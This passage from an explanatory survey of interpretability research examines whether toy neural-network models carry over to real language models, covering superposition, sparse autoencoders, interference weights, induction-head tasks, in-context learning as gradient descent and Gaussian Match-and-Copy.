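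The modular addition network has more than 200,000 parameters, about 500 times as many as the 432-parameter network, so parameter count is a poor guide to how hard a network is to explain. Part of the difference in difficulty comes from the standard of explanation, because Nanda and colleagues did not have to derive their network's accuracy from its weights. But the networks themselves also differ. Most neurons in the modular addition network each work at a single frequency, so researchers can study them in groups. The 432-parameter network seems to lack this redundancy.

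### Attempts since January 2026

Several readers attempted the challenge in comments on the post. One found that a simple formula describes four of the neurons well. The formula uses the largest number so far, the second largest, and how long ago the largest appeared. Martin Keane found that removing almost any neuron badly hurts accuracy, and that the network becomes 100% accurate if every input except the two largest is set to zero. Its errors therefore come from interference by the smaller numbers. According to Keane, the neurons' values follow a spiral as the network processes the list, and the angle along the spiral records a number's position. Hilton replied that this seemed to be getting close and asked for an estimate of the network's accuracy derived from the weights.

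Keane then found that the pattern of active neurons is quite stable after a large input. Once that pattern is known, the rest of the computation is linear and much easier to analyse. In a later comment that appears to be about the same models, Hilton called the progress over six months "fairly marginal" and knew of no specific work on them outside the comments. The lack of a full explanation may therefore be partly due to how few people have tried to find one. There is no sign yet of a serious attempt by AI agents, which could search for explanations far more persistently than a few interested readers.

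AI has played a larger part in a related contest, in which the Alignment Research Center (ARC) and the competition platform AIcrowd invited entrants to estimate the average output of networks with random weights. In the warm-up round, the best methods appeared to be variants of ARC's algorithm combined with trained networks, and many entries seemed to have been written with the help of language models. ARC then increased the networks' depth from 8 to 32 hidden layers, because its existing methods scale poorly with depth. But networks with random weights have not learned an algorithm, so a winning method might fail on the 432-parameter model.

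## When a toy result does not carry over

A complete explanation of a small network would still leave open whether large networks work the same way. Researchers have debated this most for a toy model that Anthropic published in 2022. The model showed how a network can store more concepts than it has dimensions, and it changed what much of the field studied. As of late 2026, researchers still disagree about how much of it applies to real language models.

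### More features than dimensions

In interpretability research, a "feature" is a property of the input that a network represents, such as a curve in an image or the language of a text. Researchers could interpret a layer one neuron at a time if every feature had its own neuron, but they kept finding polysemantic neurons, which respond to several things that seem unrelated. The best-known example is a neuron in an image model that fired for both cats' faces and the fronts of cars.

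Superposition would explain this. A network in superposition stores more features than it has dimensions by giving them overlapping directions. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, looked for it in a network whose features they had chosen themselves. The network receives a list $x$ of *n* feature values, compresses it to *m* numbers, and has to restore the original list:

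$$h = Wx, \qquad x' = \text{ReLU}(W^{\top}h + b) = \text{ReLU}(W^{\top}Wx + b)$$

Column *i* of $W$ is the direction that stores feature *i*, and $b$ is a learned constant for each feature. A feature is 0 with probability *S*, its sparsity, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. The loss is the squared error, with each feature weighted by its importance $I_i$:

$$L = \sum_x \sum_i I_i\,(x_i - x'_i)^2$$

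In the smallest case, two features have to fit into one dimension. The network can keep one feature and ignore the other, or it can store them in opposite directions, +1 and −1. Suppose it stores both, and the features are 0.8 and 0. Then *h* is 0.8, and the two outputs are 0.8 and −0.8 before ReLU sets the negative one to 0, which makes both correct. But if the second feature is 0.5 instead of 0, *h* is 0.3, and the outputs are 0.3 and 0, which are both wrong.

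Sharing a dimension therefore does damage only when both features are active. If each is active with probability *p* and they are equally important, the expected loss is $p^2/3$ with sharing. If the network ignores the second feature and always outputs its average, the expected loss is $p/3 - p^2/4$:

| How often each feature is active | Loss if the network ignores one | Loss if they share |
|---|---|---|
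| Always | 0.083 | 0.333 |
| Half the time | 0.104 | 0.083 |
| 5% of the time | 0.016 | 0.001 |

Sharing is better when *p* is below 4/7 (about 0.57). If the second feature is a tenth as important, *p* has to be below 0.16, because storing an unimportant feature isn't worth much damage to an important one. Elhage and colleagues found that trained networks also switched sharply between these solutions. Without the ReLU, the −0.8 would remain as an error, and a linear network never benefits from sharing.

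With five features and two dimensions, a network whose features are always active stores the two most important at right angles and ignores the rest. When the features are equally important and each is active 5% of the time, the network stores all five, with their directions 72 degrees apart, so that they form a regular pentagon. If only feature 1 is active, with a value of 1, the outputs are roughly:

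| Feature | Angle from feature 1 | Before ReLU | After ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0° | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 and 5 | 72° | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| 3 and 4 | 144° | −0.81 | 0 |

The 0.31 is interference from feature 1. The network reduces it with a negative bias and slightly longer vectors. With a bias of −0.1, for example, feature 1 can still come out as 1 while its neighbours' outputs fall to 0.24. If one of the features becomes much rarer than the others, the pentagon stretches and then collapses into two opposite pairs, and the network drops the rare feature.

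Elhage and colleagues trained a toy model to represent 400 features in 30 dimensions, and the features formed pairs, triangles, pentagons and tetrahedra. They wrote that this geometry seemed "too elegant to be true" and might be peculiar to the toy model, and that it was very unclear what would generalize to real networks.

The toy model gives clearer evidence about how features are stored than about how neurons behave. Its basic version has only directions in the compressed layer, not neurons, so it resembles a residual stream more than an MLP layer. To study neurons, Elhage and colleagues added a ReLU to that layer. Many neurons then represented a single feature each when features were common, but neurons became polysemantic when features were rare. However, copying inputs to outputs doesn't require the extra ReLU, and the network bypassed it wherever possible. Elhage and colleagues saw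 this as a major drawback and moved on to computing absolute values, a task that does require the ReLU.

### The turn to sparse autoencoders

If neurons are arbitrary mixtures, researchers need something else to study. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, describe how the idea of superposition led the field to replace neurons with learned dictionaries of features. The standard tool is the sparse autoencoder, a second network that roughly reverses the toy's compression. It expands a layer's activations $a$ into a much longer list $f$, and then reconstructs them:

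$$f = \text{ReLU}(W_e a + b_e), \qquad \hat a = W_d f + b_d, \qquad \text{loss} = \lVert a - \hat a\rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i$$

The last term penalises activity, so only a few entries of $f$ are active at a time. Researchers hope that each column of $W_d$ is then the direction of one real feature. In *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023), Anthropic applied this method to a one-layer transformer with 512 neurons and mostly analysed a dictionary of 4,096 features.

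Dictionary learning assumes, as the toy model does, that features are fixed directions, that they add up, and that few are active at once. It returns a dictionary whether or not the network uses those features. A readable dictionary is therefore only weak evidence that the network represents features in superposition.

### Were the neurons ever tangled?

Some of the strongest criticism comes from a researcher who helped introduce the idea. In 2019, Nick Cammarata and Chris Olah found a circuit in InceptionV1, an image-recognition network, in which a car feature seemed to spread over neurons that detect dogs. They concluded that the network was storing the car feature in a combination of unrelated neurons, from which later layers could recover it.

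In October 2026, Cammarata withdrew this interpretation in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. No later neuron reads that combination, and Cammarata knows of no second published circuit with the right shape. The paper attributes the many unreadable neurons in InceptionV1's last layer to architectural problems and weak tools. After ordinary improvements to the architecture, with the same model size and training data, 99–100% of that layer's neurons were easy to interpret.

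Cammarata also trained versions of the improved network across a 300-fold range of sizes. In the smaller networks, neurons covered broader categories. A small network might have one neuron for many kinds of car, while a larger one has separate neurons for specific cars. If the basic toy result carried over, neurons in the smaller networks should have mixed more unrelated things.

The toy could hardly have produced a general car neuron, because its features are independent random numbers that don't resemble each other. Elhage and colleagues also tried pairs of features that always occur together. When the network had too few dimensions to represent both features separately, it merged them into one direction. Cammarata's result is therefore stronger evidence against modelling image features as independent than against the calculation about sharing.

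In a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, an open language model, Cammarata counted each neuron's positive and negative activations separately, as two "poles". Roughly 90% of poles had one main job, another 7% had two related jobs, and 2–4% were not yet understood. Many neurons that look polysemantic seem to have developed in small steps. One that detected "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

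Cammarata acknowledges that the 90% figure varies with the threshold for weak activations and with what counts as one thing. It also depends on how the audit counts poles. In the toy's simplest form of superposition, a positive value stands for one feature and a negative value for another. The audit would count a neuron like that as clean because each pole represents one feature, even if the two features were unrelated. The audit is therefore good evidence against neurons that mix many unrelated concepts, but weaker evidence against neurons that combine two.

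Tigges and colleagues provide more of the data, from a larger Qwen model. Given a short description of a neuron, a second model could predict with 95% accuracy whether the neuron would fire in a passage. This test was fairly easy because the comparison was with random text. In a harder test, they replaced a neuron's activations with ones simulated from the description, which repaired 73% of the repairable damage caused by removing the neuron. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

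They also found that zeroing the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations raised the loss by only 2.9%. That result comes from one model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) repeated the measurement in 23 open models with the same limit on the loss. On each token, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but a larger number of them. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, while the number rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. So even if individual neurons are readable, a researcher has to read more of them to explain one prediction by a larger model. The measurement can't settle the dispute for either side, because it doesn't show whether those neurons mix concepts, and superposition also depends on sparse activity.

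### What a neuron adds

*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) looks at what an MLP neuron adds to the residual stream, whereas earlier studies mostly looked at which inputs make a neuron fire. A neuron always adds the same vector, multiplied by its activation. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct promotes the word "John" both in a prompt about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and in one about the author of the fourth Gospel. Its inputs make the neuron look polysemantic, but its contribution is the same in both cases.

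Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. This makes it much less likely that ordinary neurons write tangled mixtures, which many researchers had assumed they do. But two features that share a dimension with opposite signs would rarely appear in one contribution, because the neuron can't add and subtract the same vector at once. The result leaves open whether features share dimensions in this way, as does the count of poles.

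They also found that changing a fact usually takes changes to many neurons, though these neurons generally represent concepts related to the fact. A companion study, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), used neurons directly as detectors of harmful text. The neurons generally did better than keyword or similarity search, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. That is a respectable result for a method that requires no extra training, and it doesn't depend on whether every neuron has exactly one meaning.

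Polysemantic neurons do not prove that a model uses superposition. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* describes several ways to get one without the other. Suppose a layer has two neurons and represents two features along the directions (1, 1) and (1, −1). Each neuron responds to both features, but there is no superposition, because there are no more features than neurons and the directions are at right angles, so the features don't interfere. Conversely, a model could have fully interpretable neurons and still store far more features in its residual stream than the stream has dimensions.

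Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects something like superposition in the residual stream of a typical, well-trained model that is close to its capacity, but not in the MLP neurons. Linsefors argues that having it everywhere would cause too much noise, and that the residual stream has the greater need for compression. This expectation rests on reasoning rather than measurement, but it fits both the toy result and the evidence on neurons. There is now less support for inferring, from the fact that superposition is possible, that it explains why neurons look tangled.

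### Interference in a trained transformer

In *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) treat $W^{\top}W$ as a table of the weights connecting features. In a network that only has to copy its input, each feature should connect to itself with a weight of 1 and to the others with a weight of 0. In the pentagon, however, each feature's weights are about 1, 0.31, −0.81, −0.81 and 0.31. The other four are interference weights, which result from the compression and either worsen the predictions or have no effect.

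Olah and colleagues trained two toy networks from different random starts, each with 100 features in 20 dimensions. The useful weights were strongly positive in both networks, while the interference weights in one were unrelated to those in the other. *Towards Monosemanticity* had reported a similar pattern in a small language model. But Olah and colleagues used undertrained toy networks because these matched the language model better, and they then had to search for a more elaborate toy in which useful and interference weights had similar sizes. Their results show that interference *could* have produced the pattern in the language model, but they are weaker evidence than a successful prediction would be.

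*Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, August 2026) looked for interference directly in a one-layer transformer with 2.9 million parameters, trained on English text and code. The model's vocabulary of 4,096 tokens shared a 256-dimensional residual stream, so the tokens could not all have independent directions.

They then multiplied out the model's matrices to get a separate weight for each direct connection. For the MLP layer they used a transcoder, which is similar to a sparse autoencoder but predicts the layer's output from its input. This expanded the 2.9 million parameters into about 331 million "virtual weights".

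The model can finish the word ACETYLCHOLINE by predicting "E" after "IN". But the largest direct weight from "IN" promotes "utions", a token that never follows "IN" in the training data. Whenever this weight affects the output, it makes the prediction worse, though the harm is small because other parts of the model outweigh it. The weight's input and output are both vocabulary tokens, so the example doesn't depend on a sparse autoencoder or any other learned dictionary. It is the clearest evidence so far that the toy's trade-off also occurs in a trained transformer.

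To find such weights systematically, Turner and colleagues measured how much each one affects the output. If a weight adds the amounts $a$ to the logits, and the model's probabilities are $p$, its "effectiveness" is

$$\text{effectiveness} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\bigl[\text{Var}_p(a)\bigr]$$

averaged over the text. Suppose a weight adds 3 to the logit of a single token. If that token has a probability of one half, this gives 1.125 nats, but if its probability is one in 10,000, it gives only 0.00045. A large weight can therefore have almost no effect if it promotes a token that other parts of the model have already made very unlikely. "Helpfulness" measures something else, namely how much the average loss rises when the researcher removes the weight. It is negative for a harmful weight.

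Useful and harmful weights occurred at every size, so a researcher who reads only the largest weights would miss some circuits and find others that do nothing. Effectiveness was a better guide than size. Removing the least effective 70% of weights raised the loss by about 0.01 nats, and removing 85% raised it by 0.07. The great majority of the most effective weights were helpful.

The experiment gives much less support to another idea from 2022, that a real network is a noisy version of a larger, very sparse one. If so, removing the interference should leave a small set of meaningful connections. In a random sample, however, nearly half of the virtual weights were helpful on average. Turner and colleagues estimate that about 2.4% of the weights provide 90% of the total helpfulness, but that would still be 8 million weights, nearly three times the number of parameters in the original model.

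Turner and colleagues suspect that tokens and transcoder features are the wrong units, and that the model would look sparser in better ones. They may be right, but we would expect researchers to suspect this even if no sparse version existed. The model is also tiny, and its loss was still falling when training stopped, so a large model could have quite a different amount of interference.

The toy is also built on the assumption that features are directions. It can't test this, because it supplies features as separate numbers and stores each along a direction. In *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Hewitt (2026) trained a single steering vector (a vector added to a model's activations to change its behaviour) that steers a language model towards four different tasks when applied at four different strengths. If a direction stood for one concept and its length for the intensity,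 increasing the strength should intensify the same behaviour. The experiment shows that we can't assume a direction has one meaning, but it doesn't show that models normally store concepts this way, because Hewitt optimised the vector to have this effect.

### A task with its own circuits

The superposition toy was meant to imitate a general property of networks. Other toys imitate a specific task, and a network trained only on that task may solve it in ways that would be useless elsewhere. One example is a simple test of induction with 24-letter sequences, each made of a random block of six letters repeated four times, as in ABCDEF ABCDEF ABCDEF ABCDEF. A model with induction heads should be able to predict everything after the first block.

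The experimenter trained small attention-only transformers with four heads per layer and 5,000 to 10,000 parameters. One had two ordinary layers, and another had one layer with smeared keys, which let a head match the previous token without an earlier layer.

Both models learned never to predict the same letter twice in a row. The smeared-key model also developed "anti-induction heads", which attend to the last few letters and make them less likely to come next. This works because each block has so few letters. Ruling out one of six equally likely letters reduces the loss by 0.18 nats, whereas ruling out one of 50,000 equally likely tokens reduces it by 0.00002. An ordinary language model would gain almost nothing from such a head. (The anti-induction heads in larger language models are different, because they pick out the particular token that induction would promote.)

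The ban on repeated letters causes errors when a block contains doubles, such as AABBCC. The experimenter predicted this failure from the weights and then confirmed it:

| | One layer, smeared keys | Two layers |
|---|---|---|
| Average loss on random sequences | 1.24 | 1.40 |
| Average loss on sequences with doubled letters | 2.31 | 2.31 |

A perfect model would average about 0.8 nats on random sequences, because only the first six letters are unpredictable. So neither model had fully solved the task it was supposed to illustrate.

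The two models also behaved differently outside their training data. After two different blocks, such as XYZRST ABCDEF, the smeared-key model tended to repeat the second block, while the two-layer model strongly favored going back to the first. The smeared-key model seemed to copy whichever letter was five places back, which gives the right answer without any matching when blocks are exactly six letters long. Someone who looked only at the loss might have concluded that both models had learned roughly the same thing.

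The Mary-and-John task raises a similar problem. A one-layer network with two heads can learn to solve a synthetic version perfectly, while the circuit that Wang and colleagues found in GPT-2 small has 26 heads. The two-head network shows what is sufficient for the task. GPT-2 small also had to learn to predict the rest of its training text, and its training did not reward finding the smallest circuit for this task.

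Reverse engineering such toys still worked, since reading the weights revealed a failure that the average loss did not show. A larger alphabet and blocks of varying length would also remove some of the shortcuts. The problem arises only when someone treats a circuit found in the toy as one that language models share. Testing a *pretrained* model on a repeated random string avoids this problem, because the model did not learn its circuits from that string.

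### The same answers by another method

A toy network and a language model may both learn from examples in the prompt, but in different ways. In their influential paper *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* (2022), Johannes von Oswald and colleagues trained transformers on linear regression. Each prompt contains pairs of inputs $x_i$ and outputs $y_i$ that follow a new linear rule, $y = w \cdot x$, and the model has to predict the output for a final input $x_q$.

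An ordinary program could find *w* by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts a guess to reduce the error. If the guess starts at zero, one step with a step size $\eta$ on *N* examples gives

$$\hat w = \frac{\eta}{N}\sum_i y_i x_i, \qquad \text{so the prediction is} \quad \hat w \cdot x_q = \frac{\eta}{N}\sum_i y_i\,(x_i \cdot x_q)$$

An attention head without softmax can compute the same sum. Its query holds $x_q$, its keys hold the inputs $x_i$, and its values hold the outputs $y_i$. Suppose the rule is to double the input, and the examples are 1 → 2 and 2 → 4. For a final input of 3, the sum is 2 × 3 + 4 × 6 = 30, and averaging over the two examples gives 15. Multiplying by a step size of 0.4 gives 6, the right answer, while a step size of 0.2 gives 3. With more than one dimension, a single step is rarely enough, but additional layers can perform more steps.

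Von Oswald and colleagues found that a trained one-layer network with this kind of attention made almost the same predictions as one step of gradient descent. Deeper networks did better than plain gradient descent by also correcting for the shape of the input data. They suggested that induction heads might be a special case of the same process.

The explanation is convincing for those networks, but it may not describe transformers in general, even on linear regression. Deqing Fu and colleagues (2023) found that the successive layers of standard transformers matched the iterative Newton method, a faster algorithm, better than they matched gradient descent. As with the clock and pizza networks for modular addition, we cannot infer the algorithm from the task alone.

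Lingfeng Shen, Aayush Mishra and Daniel Khashabi questioned whether the result extends to language models in *Do Pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?* (2023). Von Oswald's networks were trained directly on regression prompts, whereas language models acquire few-shot learning from ordinary text. The order of the examples affects language models' few-shot answers but not the sum above. Shen and colleagues also compared putting examples in LLaMA-7B's prompt with training the model on the same examples by gradient descent, and found that the two changed its output probabilities in different ways.

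This is good evidence that a prompt doesn't have the same effect as ordinary training. It is weaker evidence against the original idea that the network performs gradient descent on a small linear model it represents internally. Training all of LLaMA's weights doesn't test that idea, and attention that depends on position could make internal gradient descent sensitive to order. Shen and colleagues concluded that the equivalence remained an open hypothesis.

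Evidence that language models learn in context by gradient descent has also been hard to interpret. In *In-context Learning and Gradient Descent Revisited* (2023), Gilad Deutch and colleagues found that some measures of similarity between the two gave comparable scores for untrained models, which can't learn from a prompt. Similarity on these measures therefore can't show that a trained model uses gradient descent. Nobody has shown that function vector heads, which matter more for few-shot accuracy in larger models, take gradient steps.

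### One head on all kinds of text

Studying the real model avoids the risk that a toy model uses a different mechanism, but a narrow set of prompts can still mislead researchers. In *HeadVis*, Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) introduced a tool that shows how an attention head behaves across a large sample of text. They used it on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku, partly to revisit heads that earlier studies had explained using specific tasks. They found that a head's behaviour on all text rarely matched what the narrow task had suggested.

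One of these heads helps the model keep track of the length of a line of text. At a newline, it attends back to an earlier newline, and with help from other heads it computes the line's width. On ordinary text, the same head also connects the pieces of long words, attending from "ability" back to "interpret" in "interpretability". It does the same for years, which the tokenizer splits after the first digit, so 1776 becomes "1" and "776". A researcher who studied only line breaks would mistake tracking line length for the head's whole function.

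These three behaviours formed separate clusters in the head's queries, keys and outputs, and they covered most of the examples that Luger and colleagues looked at. But the descriptions were incomplete. When the researchers tried every year from 1000 to 1999, the head attended strongly only up to 1986, although the individual examples had suggested that it connected the two parts of any year in that range.

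Studying a head on a narrow task can also make it seem more specialised than it is. Earlier work had found a head that selects the answer to a multiple-choice question by attending to the correct option and copying its label. But none of the texts on which the head was most active were multiple-choice questions. It also worked in dialogue and in a function that classifies sentiment, each time attending to something the model had marked as relevant and copying it. Luger and colleagues think this is probably one general behaviour. They aren't fully convinced because they examined only a handful of examples and could not describe the behaviour precisely enough to test it on every text.

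Attention patterns can mislead even when the researcher has plenty of text. In a passage about a trip to Zambia, another head attended from "Ivory", in "Ivory Coast", to the word "a". An earlier head had written information about Zambia at that position, and the later head was responding to a country that didn't fit the rest of the passage, not to the word "a" itself. Replacing "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia" reduced the attention from 0.87 to 0.08.

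A head that responds strongly to the right part of a prompt may not help the model, as *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations* showed with its "cancellers". Researchers therefore have to intervene on a head to find out whether it helps.

Defenders of toy tasks can point to induction as the exception. Luger and colleagues searched for induction heads on ordinary text instead of repeated random strings, and found them throughout the model. Heads in early layers often copied literally, while those in the middle layers matched more loosely. In a poem, one head attended from "gleam" to the line break after "dream". It had matched the "ee" sounds at the ends of the lines, then copied the line break as an ordinary induction head would. Olsson and colleagues had proposed something close to this, a familiar copying step with a more abstract way of finding what to copy, but could not trace it in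 their large models. The evidence concerns individual heads and relies on a learned dictionary of 10 million features, so any faults in that approach would affect it too.

Several toy models contain attention superposition, in which one behaviour is spread over several heads and no single head makes sense alone, but Luger and colleagues know of no confirmed example in a real language model. The line-width head is not enough to confirm one, because a head can write to many directions and so could perform three unrelated tasks without any superposition. Luger and colleagues would like someone to find a real example first and then build a toy model that reproduces it.

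## What a new toy problem needs to show

Most toy problems have started from a task that looked simple enough to solve, and not from a behaviour already found in a real model. Researchers have no agreed standard for deciding which of these tasks are worth studying. The criteria in this table are a synthesis, drawn from what went right and wrong with earlier toys:

| Criterion | Test |
|---|---|
| Real models show the behaviour | Measure it in a pretrained model, on ordinary text if possible |
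| No shortcut solves the task | Work out how well each simpler strategy would score, and try inputs on which it fails |
| The right answer is known | Calculate the best possible prediction and compare the network with it, case by case |
| The same circuit keeps forming | Retrain with other random seeds, sizes and architectures, and count the failures |
| The result yields a measurement or prediction for larger models | Write it down before looking at a larger model |
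| The circuit is load-bearing in larger models | Remove it there, and measure the quantity that the claim is about |
| Intermediate steps connect the toy to the real case | Change one property of the data or the network at a time |

How much each criterion matters depends on the claim. Sanford and colleagues proved that a one-layer transformer can't do induction efficiently, and their theorem would be true even if no language model had an induction head. A claim that large models rely on a particular circuit must meet nearly all the criteria in the table.

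Shortcuts are probably the most common problem. In the task with repeated six-letter blocks, testing the model on seven-letter blocks would have shown whether it was merely copying the letter five places back. Calculating how well each simple strategy would perform also helps. Edelman and colleagues could tell that their models were counting single symbols because they knew what loss that strategy gives.

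We can know the right answer to every input without knowing which algorithm a network uses to compute it. In modular addition, for example, some networks use the "clock" algorithm and others use the "pizza" algorithm.

The measure has to match the claim because a circuit can matter for one ability and not another. In larger models, induction heads matter for token-loss difference but hardly at all for few-shot tasks with new answers. Showing that the circuit is present is also not enough. Sabry and Belz's artificial snippets gave small models slightly more induction heads without making them better few-shot learners.

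### Small steps between toy and real

Liu calls the last criterion interpolation. If we fully understand a toy and the real model behaves differently, the behaviour must change somewhere on the path between them, and finding that point shows which property was responsible. In one of Liu's examples, a diffusion model, a type of image generator, showed an odd phenomenon when trained on small photographs in ten classes. A student reproduced it with two-dimensional data and a small network, but the quantity they had measured in the toy didn't transfer to the real model. Liu suggested keeping the full-size network and cutting the data to ten images, one per class.

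Researchers can also start from the real data and simplify it. In another project, a student built a simple dataset but could not make it complex enough to reproduce the real model's behavior. The team then noticed that they could simplify the real data by adjusting one of its settings.

Research on induction heads already includes a few experiments that each changed one thing, although nobody planned them as a series. The smeared-key experiment changed one part of the architecture. HAPAX changed only which tokens counted towards the loss, and kept the text and the network the same. Because each experiment changed so little, there are few possible explanations for any difference in its results.

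### Gaussian Match-and-Copy

Gonon, Cordonnier and Boumal (2026), in *Gaussian Match-and-Copy*, designed a task that a model can solve only by looking back at the context. It uses random vectors instead of words, and each example takes four steps to generate:

1. Draw *T* context vectors $e_1, \dots, e_T$ independently from the same Gaussian distribution, with mean zero.
2. Pick a hidden position $t_0$ at random. It can be any position except the last.
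3. Make a query that resembles the vector at that position, $e = C e_{t_0} + \xi$, where $C$ is a fixed matrix and $\xi$ is noise.
4. Set the target to a version of the *next* vector, $v = W_V e_{t_0+1} + \varepsilon$, where $W_V$ is another fixed matrix and $\varepsilon$ is more noise.

The model sees the context and the query and has to output the target. Suppose there are four vectors with two dimensions each, the matrices change nothing, and the query is (0.9, 0.1):

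| Position | Vector | Dot product with the query |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (−0.5, 1.0) | −0.35 |
| 2 | (1.0, 0.2) | 0.92 |
| 3 | (0.3, −1.1) | 0.16 |
| 4 | (−0.9, −0.4) | −0.85 |

Position 2 is the best match, so the answer is the vector at position 3, (0.3, −1.1). With only two dimensions, random vectors often resemble each other. This happens less often in Gonon and colleagues' standard version, which has 16 dimensions.

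Memorising doesn't help because every example has new vectors, and the matched vector is unrelated to the one after it. Copying from a fixed distance fails too, because the match's position is random. Every context vector has the same distribution, so a model can identify the match only by its correlation with the query. In an earlier task by Pierre Marion and colleagues, the vector to be found had a different mean from the others, so a model could pick it out without comparing it with anything.

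A model that does no matching does best by averaging all the vectors that might be the answer. Leaving noise aside, this removes 1/(*T* − 1) of the squared error, which is one seventh with the standard eight context vectors and about a thousandth with 1,024. So this task, like the Markov-chain task, allows a crude strategy, but the strategy reduces the error very little.

Gonon and colleagues trained networks with the Llama 3 and GPT-2 architectures on this task. The loss stayed on a plateau, dropped sharply, and levelled off near the limit set by the noise. They scored each head for previous-token attention and for induction attention. Both scores stayed near chance during the plateau and rose to almost 1 as the loss dropped. The previous-token head was always in an earlier layer than the induction head. This held for networks with 2 to 32 layers, contexts of up to 1,024 vectors, and vectors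 of up to 1,024 dimensions. Some settings delayed the drop or made it less sharp, and some runs never learned the task, but every run that solved it had both kinds of head.

This simultaneous rise is better evidence about what the circuit does than the one Olsson and colleagues saw in language models, where many other circuits could have formed during the same period of training. The toy task requires retrieval, so the drop in loss can reflect little else.

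To check that the heads had learned more than the statistics of Gaussian vectors, the experimenters froze the attention layers of a trained network and trained only new input and output layers on Omniglot, the handwritten characters that Chan and colleagues used. The network reached 90% accuracy with at most a third of the computation that a new network needed. The circuit is evidently abstract, but labelling Omniglot characters is itself a match-and-copy task, so the experiment shows transfer only from one toy task to another.

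Architectures also differ in how well they learn the task. Gonon and colleagues compared transformers with a recurrent network and three newer designs that don't use attention (S4, H3 and Hyena), all with about 2.5 to 3 million parameters. The transformers reached the noise limit, while the others stalled at a much higher loss even with 30 times as many training steps. The results for H3 and Hyena are surprising, because their designers built them to do well on associative recall, a very similar task with discrete tokens. Evidently, a small change in a toy task can reverse how well an architecture does on it, which is a reason not to rely on any single toy task.

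### What the proof covers

The Gaussian set-up is also simple enough for a theorem. Gonon and colleagues took a two-layer network, fixed the previous-token head and the copying step at their ideal values, and trained only the matrix that compares the query with the context. In the example, suppose that this matrix multiplies every dot product by a number *s* before softmax. The possible matches are positions 1 to 3, and the correct one receives these shares of attention:

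| *s* | Attention to the correct match |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.57 |
| 3 | 0.89 |
| 10 | 0.9995 |

The share never quite reaches 1, so the error keeps shrinking as the weights grow. The weights could grow in many directions. Under the theorem, if training drives the error to zero and some technical conditions hold, they settle on the direction that separates the correct match from its closest competitor by the widest margin. Their size then grows with the logarithm of training time. In some experiments the weights had not fully lined up with this direction by the end of training, and Gonon and colleagues can't tell whether they were still moving toward it.

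The theorem doesn't explain the sudden drop in loss. It takes the previous-token step and the copying step as given, and Singh and colleagues found that the loss fell almost smoothly once they supplied both. Gonon and colleagues list the sharp drop in deeper transformers among their open questions.

### What Gaussian Match-and-Copy leaves untested

Gaussian Match-and-Copy does better than most toy tasks on shortcuts, known answers and repeatability. It does less well on the criteria that concern larger models. Its main experiments involve no language model, and the phase change and two heads it reproduces were already known from language models. It has not yet led to a prediction about language models that nobody had already measured.

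Excluding shortcuts also limits what a task can show. Language models can memorise pairs of words as well as look them up in the context, and Gibson and colleagues found that competition between memory and context determines which circuit a small network keeps. A task with nothing to memorise can't show how that competition turns out. It also has exactly one match per example, while a word in a real text may have occurred ten times, followed by a different word each time.

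An experimenter could interpolate between the toy task and real text by restoring these features one at a time. The vectors might first be drawn from a fixed vocabulary, then some pairs might recur across examples so that memorising them becomes useful, and then some tokens might be made much more common than others. If the previous-token and induction heads stopped forming at one of these steps, the feature added at that step would be the one to investigate in real text.

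The matrix $C$ and the noise in the query could be even more useful, because they set how closely the query resembles its match and so let the task include loose matches as well as exact ones. Olsson and colleagues proposed that large models match loosely when they translate, and Feucht and colleagues found that the heads that copy words mostly differ from those that copy random tokens. Training on a mixture of exact and loose matches would show whether one head handles both or two kinds of head form. The result would be a prediction to test on the heads of a language model.

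### A task that copying cannot solve

A model that completes a list of countries and capitals has to produce a capital that is not in the prompt. Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Induction Heads*, built a toy version of this problem, which they call in-context meta-learning. There are 64 items and 32 labels, and each of three tasks assigns labels to the items differently. Every prompt shows four items with their labels, all from the same task, and then a new item to label. Part of such a set-up might look like this:

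| Item | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | A | C | D |
| Dog | B | A | C |
| Owl | C | D | B |

If the prompt shows "dog A, owl D" and then "cat", the examples fit only task 2, so the answer is C. The item to be labelled never appears among the examples, so the model can't find its label by looking for an earlier occurrence.

The network had two attention layers with one head each, followed by a small classifier. Its accuracy rose in three jumps, and the attention pattern changed at each:

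| Phase | First layer | Second layer | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The query attends to itself | The query attends to itself | 30–40% |
| 2 | The query attends to the labels | The query attends to itself | About 75% |
| 3 | Each label attends to its item | The query attends to the labels | 100% |

In phase 1 the network does not use the examples. It has memorised three possible labels for "cat", and its answer is correct about a third of the time. In phase 3 the first layer joins each label to its item, much as a previous-token head does for induction. The second layer then uses the joined pairs to identify the task.

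Phase 2 is the surprising one, because the network looks at the labels without checking which items they belong to. Minegishi and colleagues worked out why this helps in a simpler version with two tasks, in which no two items share a label within a task. Suppose the label for "cat" is A in one task and C in the other. If C turns up as the label of some other item in the prompt, it can't be the label for "cat", so the answer must be A. With *K* items and four examples, the wrong option turns up with probability 4/(*K* − 1). The network is then certain, and otherwise it guesses between the two:

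| Number of items | Expected accuracy from labels alone |
|---|---|
| 8 | 79% |
| 16 | 63% |
| 32 | 56% |

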